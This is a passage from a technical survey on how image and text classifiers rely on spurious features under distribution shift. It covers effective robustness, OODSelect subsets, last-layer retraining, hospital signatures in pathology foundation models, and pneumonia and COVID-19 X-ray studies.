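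For ImageNetV2, the baseline can be the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the raw percentages: $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$. Suppose network A scores 80% on the original photos and 75% on the new ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. The baseline for A is $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6$, so its effective robustness is $75 - 68.6 = 6.4$ points. For B, the baseline is 79.7 and the effective robustness is −3.7 points. B is slightly more accurate than A on the new photos, but less accurate than its score on the original photos would predict.

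Effective robustness depends on the baseline. By the same formula, the Fisher-vector model from the table should score 18.8% on the new photos. It scored 24.1%, so this old method would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points. If we assume instead that it lost 0.34 on the probit scale, the expected score is 23.5% and its effective robustness falls to 0.6 points. Taori and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fitting the line on a logit scale, which transforms percentages in much the same way as the probit scale.

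A method can also raise effective robustness by making a network worse on ordinary images. To detect this, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes. On one dataset of neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had lowered their accuracy on the shifted frames.

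In their tests, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The largest gain they highlight on new collections of photos was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000. More data did not always help. Two networks that used the same collection of 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

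### CLIP and the role of training data

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and Jia and colleagues note that its zero-shot accuracy holds up well under natural shifts. It therefore seemed to be an exception to the line, which led to a debate about whether its advantage came from the captions, the variety of the images or training images that resembled the test sets.

Effective robustness is hard to interpret for a network trained on web images, because the baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet. For those networks, the original ImageNet photos are in-distribution and the new ones are not. For a network trained on web images, neither set is necessarily closer to the training data. If such a network scores 75% on both sets, the formula gives it 12 points of effective robustness, because the ImageNetV2 baseline for 75% is about 63%. It gets those points even though both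 sets may be equally close to its training data.

A network trained only on ImageNet photos has to generalise from photos to drawings when tested on ImageNet-Sketch. A network trained on web images has probably seen many drawings already, so its high accuracy could be ordinary in-distribution accuracy. If its accuracy on drawings stays high after researchers retrain it with all drawings removed from the training images, it has generalised across the shift. Training on the same images with and without captions would isolate the effect of the captions.

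In smaller networks, the content of the pretraining data seems to matter more than its quantity. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on iWildCam-WILDS, but not on CIFAR-10 or FMoW-WILDS. It also did not make OOD accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS more predictable, perhaps because everyday photos contain little information about how hospitals stain tissue.

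### Subsets that reverse the trend

Some researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over a whole test set can hide them. An invented example with 100 OOD photos shows how:

| Network | ID accuracy | 60 typical photos | 40 unusual photos | All 100 photos |
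|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Accuracy on all the photos rises with ID accuracy, although on 40 of them it falls. In a real test set, nobody knows in advance which photos belong to such a group. OODSelect, the algorithm that Salaudeen and colleagues propose, searches for them in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
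2. Record which networks classify which OOD images correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and search for the $S$ images on which the networks' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using networks that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives each image a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

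$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{ID},\, \text{acc}_{OOD}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $\text{acc}_{OOD}^{s}$ is the networks' accuracy on the weighted images, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3, the threshold that Salaudeen and colleagues use for a reversed trend. WILDS-Camelyon appears twice because they treat two hospitals as separate test sets.

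| OOD test set | Images or texts | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| WILDS-Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photos from another dataset) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| WILDS-Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
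| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. On Beery and colleagues' wildlife photos, it was 0.89 for the full set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000. The effect is much weaker on PACS.

To test whether the subsets simply contained hard or mislabelled images, the researchers selected the images that the networks misclassified most often. Accuracy on these was nearly uncorrelated with ID accuracy, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's representation often showed positive correlations too. The reversal persisted, though with a different strength, when the networks used for the search and for the final measurement had different architectures.

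The control for difficulty does not fully account for wrong labels. In a task with two classes, a network that classifies 90% of images correctly will score only 10% on images with swapped labels, while a network that classifies 70% correctly will score 30%. Better networks therefore score worse on these images, which is the pattern that OODSelect searches for. The most misclassified images could include many with swapped labels and still show no correlation overall, if they also included hard images on which better networks score higher.

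Results from image-text models count against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models zero-shot on the selected subsets and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 between accuracy on the ID data and accuracy on the subsets. If most of the subset labels were wrong, better models should have done worse on them. The argument is weaker for the two-class medical tasks, where a zero-shot model that mostly gives one answer will get similar scores on any two sets with the same mix of labels. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against treating these correlations as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen both sets in training, or neither.

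It is also unclear how coherent the subsets are. In the wildlife data, the selected photos include partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the rest look more like the training photos. The selected X-rays include a larger share of patients in the category "Pleural Other" (68%, against 61% in the full set), but almost the same share of X-rays without findings. For the other image datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe what set the selected pictures apart, and report inconsistent results. One description of the selected VLCS pictures was "x-ray or radiographic", which is implausible because VLCS consists of everyday photos.

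One argument for using average accuracy is that a hospital needs to know how a network will do on all its patients. If the mix of patients resembles the test set, the network with the higher average makes fewer mistakes, and a correlation that helps on average is arguably not spurious for that use. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge this view but respond that the affected patients still receive worse predictions. As with worst-group accuracy, the average alone is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

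A correlation does not measure the size of an effect. A correlation of −0.60 could mean that accuracy on the subset falls from 80% to 60% as ID accuracy rises, or only from 80% to 79%. In the second case, choosing the network with the best average would do little harm. The slope of the trend and the accuracies themselves matter more for that choice than the correlation does.

### Whether benchmarks shift the spurious feature at all

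Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular OOD test sets do not change the relation between spurious features and labels in a way that hurts networks relying on those features. An earlier paper from this line of work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the OOD data.

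Testing on photos from a new location may not expose a shortcut. Suppose researchers test the two cow and camel rules on photos taken in another country with new cameras, where 93% of the animals stand on their usual background. The background rule would score 93% and the shape rule 90%, so the benchmark would still rank the shortcut first.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features. They found that most of the datasets they examined from WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used collection, still showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already noted that the satellite test images in WILDS come from later years than the training images but do not reverse the training correlations. Waterbirds has the opposite limitation, because it contains a strong spurious correlation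 but no new kind of scene at test time.

The converse does not follow from the proof, so a benchmark without the line may still be a poor test of spurious features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. On Camelyon17-WILDS, OOD accuracy varied widely between training runs, which can also blur a trend. Choosing benchmarks only because they lack the line would therefore include some that are merely noisy.

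Studies also differ in how strong a correlation they count as accuracy on the line. The correlations in the original work were mostly close to 1, while the OODSelect study counts any correlation above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so networks with the same ID accuracy can still differ considerably after a shift.

A more direct approach is to find images in which a known cue does not match the label. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Testing on X-rays from another hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes. A suitable test set would contain X-rays taken before treatment.

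## Whether the representation fails or only the classifier on top

A network that recognises collapsed lungs by the patients' chest tubes may still represent the lung itself. To test this, researchers freeze everything except the classifier head and train a new head on a small set of labelled images from the shifted distribution. If accuracy recovers, the representation already contained the information and the old head used it poorly. If accuracy doesn't recover, a linear head can't extract the information from those activations, though a more complex probe might.

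Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, split the total loss of accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{ID}(c_{ID}) - A_{OOD}(c_{ID}) = \underbrace{A_{OOD}(c_{OOD}) - A_{OOD}(c_{ID})}_{\text{linear head bias}} + \underbrace{A_{ID}(c_{ID}) - A_{OOD}(c_{OOD})}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}$$

Here $c_{ID}$ is the head trained on the original data, $c_{OOD}$ is the head trained on shifted data, and $A$ is the accuracy on each kind of test data. The linear head bias is the accuracy recovered by training a new head on shifted data, and the shift sensitivity is the drop in accuracy that remains.

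The new head needs the right training data. In the cow and camel example, the head $2.9b + 2.2s$ always follows the background, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 5% when the backgrounds reverse. A new head trained on the reversed photos would score 95% again by treating sand as the sign of a cow, but the network would still be ignoring shape. On photos with balanced backgrounds, the old head scores 50% and the best new one scores 90%, which it can only do by using shape. The linear head bias is then 40 points and the shift sensitivity is 5 points.

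### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used balanced data of this kind. They trained networks normally, then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the images and the pretrained language model BERT for the texts.

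| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photos | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the new head raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points without changing the representation. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the group it performs worst on, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background is a useful clue. The gains on the two text datasets were smaller, so either the representations contained less of what the task needed or the new heads failed to extract it.

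A second test left the classifier head unchanged and removed the background from the test pictures. One network was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 91.9% on the ordinary pictures and 94.7% on the grey ones.

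Pretraining weakens this evidence, because ImageNet contains many photos of birds. The network may have had the necessary features before training on Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, a simple spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new head classified the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone. When the match was perfect, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group. A new head still reached high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles.

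These results qualify Shah and colleagues' finding about simplicity bias, because a network whose answers depend entirely on the simple feature can still represent the complex one.

Much of the preference for texture over shape seems to lie in the layers below the classifier. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this share to 34.0% by training only a new classifier on repainted images whose texture no longer indicated the class. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier raised it to 81.4% by training the whole network on the same images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell in both cases, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new classifier and to 60.3% with full training.

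Last-layer retraining also requires someone to know the spurious feature and label enough examples in which it is balanced. The network should not have trained on these examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data worked considerably less well, probably because a network that has memorised its rare training examples gives them misleadingly clear representations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method and tried it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

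### Features missing from the representation

A new head cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Shi and colleagues suspected that a network misses features more often when it trains on labels, since training does not push it to learn a second feature once the first one predicts the label. They compared ordinary supervised networks with two kinds that learn without labels. Self-supervised networks learn to give two altered versions of the same picture similar representations, and autoencoders learn to reconstruct a picture from its representation.

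The table gives post-shift accuracy with a new head. The number in brackets is the linear head bias, which is the gain over the old head in percentage points.

| Test | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, joined to a digit | 51.5% (0.8) | 86.1% (34.8) | 79.9% (29.3) |
| Shape of a coloured figure | 44.0% (10.7) | 82.7% (49.3) | 52.5% (19.1) |
| Cancer in tissue from a new hospital | 86.8% (7.4) | 89.8% (8.8) | 86.9% (31.7) |
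| Satellite images, worst region | 35.6% (6.9) | 29.6% (7.3) | 22.8% (7.3) |

In the first two tests, the simple feature (the digit or the colour) matched the label perfectly in training and was unrelated to it afterwards. The supervised network's accuracy on vehicles was close to chance (50%), even with a new head. Its representation contained almost no information about vehicles that a linear head could use, which agrees with the failure on vehicles that Kirichenko and colleagues found. The networks trained without labels had learned to represent the vehicles, but their original heads did not use that information.

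A perfect correlation is an extreme case. When Shi and colleagues weakened the link between colour and shape, the supervised network did about as well as the self-supervised ones.

The results on real data are also more mixed. On the satellite images, shift sensitivity was 37.7 points for the supervised network and only 9.1 for the self-supervised ones, a difference that Shi and colleagues stress. Adding these figures to the accuracies in the table gives starting accuracies of 73.3% and 38.7%. The supervised network lost more because it started higher, and it was still the most accurate after the shift.

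On the tissue images, the new head recovered 7.4 of the 10.9 points that the supervised network lost at the new hospital. Shi and colleagues then selected the training images so that the hospital fully determined the label. With a new head, accuracy fell to 73.4% for the supervised network and averaged 80.9% for the self-supervised ones. The three self-supervised methods ranged from 74.8% to 85.8%, so the choice of method mattered about as much as whether the network was trained without labels.

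For the real datasets, the new heads trained on a tenth of the original test images. For a collection as large as the tissue images, that is still thousands of labels from the new hospital.

### Pathology models that group images by hospital

In pathology, the spurious feature can dominate the representation itself. Developers build diagnostic classifiers on the representations of pathology foundation models, which are networks trained on very large collections of tissue images, mostly without labels. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so an image carries signs of the hospital it came from.

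De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch $i$, they found the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar representations. Their Robustness Index compares how many of these neighbours share the patch's cancer type $y_i$ with how many share its medical centre $c_i$:

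$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_{ij} = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_{ij} = c_i)}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are the cancer type and the centre of the $j$-th neighbour, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two labels being compared match and 0 otherwise. If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours have the same cancer type as the patch and 40 come from the same centre, the ratio is 0.75.

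Only Virchow2 had an index above 1. The table also shows how accurately a logistic regression predicted the cancer type and the hospital from each representation. For the two Virchow models, the regression used a shortened version of the representation.

| Model | Robustness Index | Cancer type | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
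| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

The index is a ratio, so it does not measure how much biological information a model has captured. In this dataset, two randomly chosen patches share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a hospital equally often. A network with random representations would therefore have an index of about 1 and rank above Phikon-v2, even though the regression predicted cancer type most accurately from Phikon-v2's representations.

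De Jong and colleagues ask whether models identify cancers partly by recognising the hospital. That cannot explain much of the accuracy here, because the dataset has 100 patches for each available pair of hospital and cancer type. Someone who knew only the hospital would guess the cancer type correctly 25% of the time, no better than chance. Recognising individual slides could still have helped if patches from the same slide were in both the training and the test data.

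The hospital a patch comes from does affect which errors occur. De Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the most similar training patches, so they could identify the patches that caused each error. They call such a patch a same-centre confounder if it has the wrong cancer type but comes from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five hospitals supplied patches, so a fifth of the misleading neighbours would be same-centre confounders by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours were same-centre confounders.

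A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every dimension of the representation, whereas a logistic regression can learn to give the hospital less weight. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression also more often misclassified the patches on which the nearest-neighbour classifier made centre-related errors. This is weaker evidence, since an unclear patch is hard for any classifier.

They doubt that developers can remove the hospital's influence afterwards, because the directions that encode it probably overlap with those that encode biology. Patients also differ between hospitals, so some of what looks like a hospital signature may be medically relevant.

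Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 models with a public benchmark called PathoROB. The journal version (2026) reports robustness deficits in all of them. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, report that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). A PathoROB score of 1 means full robustness, so these scores are not comparable with the original index. Ebbert and Della Corte also report that Kömen and colleagues tried correcting both the stain colours in the images and the hospital differences in the representations, but performance still dropped between hospitals.

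A press account, analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital whose earlier samples had nearly all been healthy.

The differences between models seem stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces another measure and applies it to 20 models on three benchmarks, which ranked the models similarly (a correlation of about 0.90). But the absolute values depend on the set-up. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) computes the Robustness Index from 25 neighbours instead of 50.

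Even within one hospital, models encode which slide a patch came from. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from a single institution. A classifier identified the slide for 81% to 90% of the patches, compared with 11% by guessing. Classifiers of tumour growth patterns were right 72% to 80% of the time when trained and tested on the same slide, but only 47% to 60% of the time on an unseen slide.

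Part of that gap has a simpler cause, which is that the mix of patterns differs greatly between slides. Based on the patch counts that Ebbert and Della Corte list, always guessing a slide's most common pattern would score about 55% on average, and always guessing the most common pattern overall would score about 46%. This difference accounts for about 9 of the 20 to 27 points between the two settings. The weakest models also did little better on new slides than always guessing the same pattern would.

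HistoEncoder, which was trained specifically on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature and was also the most accurate model on new slides, at 59.7%. Virchow2 had the fewest neighbours from the same slide but scored only 47.2% on new slides. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, but a representation can evidently contain a strong spurious signal and still support better predictions than one with a weaker signal.

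### Drift towards a constant answer

A shift can also weaken the representation as a whole. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as images become less familiar, networks' outputs often approach the "optimal constant solution". This is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

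Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a separate simple model to tell the original data from the shifted data. Across eight datasets, including corrupted photos, drawings and product reviews, the network's outputs were closer to the constant solution when this model could separate the two more easily. The evidence from the reviews is less convincing, because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, and those would tend to have uncertain predictions anyway.

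Kang and colleagues' explanation starts from what each layer computes, $\sigma(W\phi(x) + b)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the previous layer's representation, $W$ the weights, $b$ a bias that does not depend on the input, and $\sigma$ a non-linear function. Training aligns the weights with the few directions that training inputs mostly occupy. Unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller, increasingly so in later layers, and the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set a late layer's representation to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant solution.

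Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, and 80% of its training photos show cows. Its final bias towards "cow" might then be $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The representation of a familiar camel adds −5, giving a total of −3.61 and a 3% probability of "cow". If an unfamiliar style of picture shrinks that contribution to −0.5, the total becomes 0.89 and the probability rises to 71%. The network now answers wrongly, although the representation still favours "camel". A new head without the bias would classify the picture correctly, so a representation can shrink without losing the information. Kang and colleagues measured the size of representations and their overlap with the weights, but did not retrain heads to test what information could still be read from the representations.

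This drift occurs on unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values, so it does not contradict the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found for inputs increasingly far from the origin.

Developers can use the drift to make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant solution is a predicted reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ for each class and 0 for abstaining. The model therefore abstained more often as pictures became noisier, whereas a standard classifier almost never did.

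Outputs tend to drift toward the constant solution, but there are known exceptions. Adversarial images produced larger representations than ordinary ones and moved the outputs away from the constant solution. Speckled noise in photos had the same effect on a network that estimated age from faces, which then predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A cow on a beach could cause a similar problem, because sand is familiar to the network and would still produce a strong signal for "camel".

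### Spurious features in layers and single neurons

Retraining the head tests the final representation as a whole, but a shortcut may arise in particular layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks (2025)* compares a network trained on clean data with one trained on data that contain a shortcut. It examines how the error rate on clean test images would change if selected blocks of layers in one network had trained on the other network's data. The method distinguishes a block starting to encode the spurious feature from a block ceasing to encode the core one, two processes that head retraining can conflate.

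Other measures score individual neurons. *Deephys* (2023) averages a neuron's activation for each category, ranks the categories by these averages and compares the rankings before and after a shift. Its spurious score is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two rankings. A neuron that responds to grass would score high if grass became common behind different animals. But the measure would miss an exact reversal of the ranking, because the correlation would be −1 and the score would be 0, the same as for a neuron that had not changed.

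*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) applies another neuron-level score to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Spurious features were only partly separate from other features, and the degree of separation varied with the architecture. Deleting the neurons that respond to a background would therefore probably also remove some useful information.

As with probes, only an intervention can show whether the network uses a high-scoring neuron. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) reports that overriding 5,000 neurons in Llama2-7B, 1.4% of the total, roughly cancelled the advantage of having trained on the test questions and barely affected a model that had not trained on them.

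## Field studies in hospitals, clinics and on roads

In hospital data, spurious features come from scanners, staff routines and how patients are divided among departments, and researchers often discover them only after a network has learned them. Most of the studies below tested a trained network on images that another hospital had already collected. The eye-screening trials used networks on patients as they came in.

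### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each model on X-rays of new patients from these hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana that had supplied no training data. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

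| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on X-rays from Mount Sinai but 0.717 on those from NIH. The network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on the NIH X-rays, so more than half of the drop may be because they are harder to classify or have noisier labels. The NIH network's score dropped less between the two sites, but on Mount Sinai X-rays it was still 0.107 below the Mount Sinai network's. Neither network did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from its own site, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

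The highest score in the table, 0.931, is misleading. Pneumonia was the label for 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Therefore, in nearly three quarters of the pairs behind the pooled AUC, the positive X-ray comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, and a network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as the network trained there. It did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is mostly due to the inflated pooled score.

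A separate network identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. The metal markers that show the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Pathology representations contain similar information that identifies the hospital.

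Training on X-rays from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatient and 32.8% for emergency.

The researchers tested whether pneumonia networks use such differences by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

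| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on pooled data from the same two hospitals. Networks trained on any of the four unbalanced sets scored significantly lower in Indiana than on that pooled data. Because the researchers changed only the prevalence of pneumonia, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused these differences. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere. The Indiana scores fall as the imbalance grows, but each has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is as large as the biggest difference from the balanced network's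 score.

AUC also does not measure calibration. A network trained at either NIH or Mount Sinai gave badly calibrated probabilities at the other, and the researchers chose a new cut-off for every test set. A hospital that kept the original cut-off could have many more missed cases or false alarms than one would expect from the AUC.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the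 label perfectly. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school. Methods that train a network to ignore the source of an image also fail in this case, because ignoring the source would mean ignoring the label.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance (presumably measured relative to chance) on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own collection but poorly on the others. This was surprising because the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and one research team had published both sets. However, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over different periods.

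DeGrave and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models transferred no better. They also tested whether the drop came from a change in what the label meant, since images chosen for publication usually show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

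The researchers then looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. To test whether such cues affected the output, the researchers edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, giving the negative image the positive image's side marker raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million, and the opposite swap cut them by a factor of about 280. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. For each edit, at most four of 1,000 random control patches had a larger effect. These cues can therefore drive the output, but the edits don't measure how much of the overall drop each cue explains.

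Some shortcuts may also still work at a new hospital. Networks could still predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on outside data, and the difference in positioning between positive and negative images appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they show only that a network could use sex and beam direction, not that the COVID-19 networks did.

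The study does not show whether the networks had also encoded the disease. When the researchers trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it altered the lungs as well as the markers, so the training data did contain signs of disease. Retraining the head on data where source and diagnosis were unrelated could have tested whether the networks had encoded those signs.

How a dataset is collected affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. All three could still contain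 other shortcuts.

These failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such networks was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### Changes that arrive together

When a network is used at another hospital, the patients, equipment and labels usually all change. In the pneumonia study, the average age of patients was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while every Indiana X-ray was of an outpatient. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully determine which of these differences mattered.

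A difference in labelling alone can make a network appear to fail at a new hospital. Suppose a network flags 90 of 100 patients with pneumonia and 90 of 900 without it. A second hospital has the same kinds of patients but also labels 100 doubtful cases as positive, and the network flags 10 of these. Its measured sensitivity, the share of positive cases that it flags, falls from 90% to 50% (100 of 200). Conversely, an external test set of clear examples with carefully checked labels could make a network look better than it does at its original hospital.

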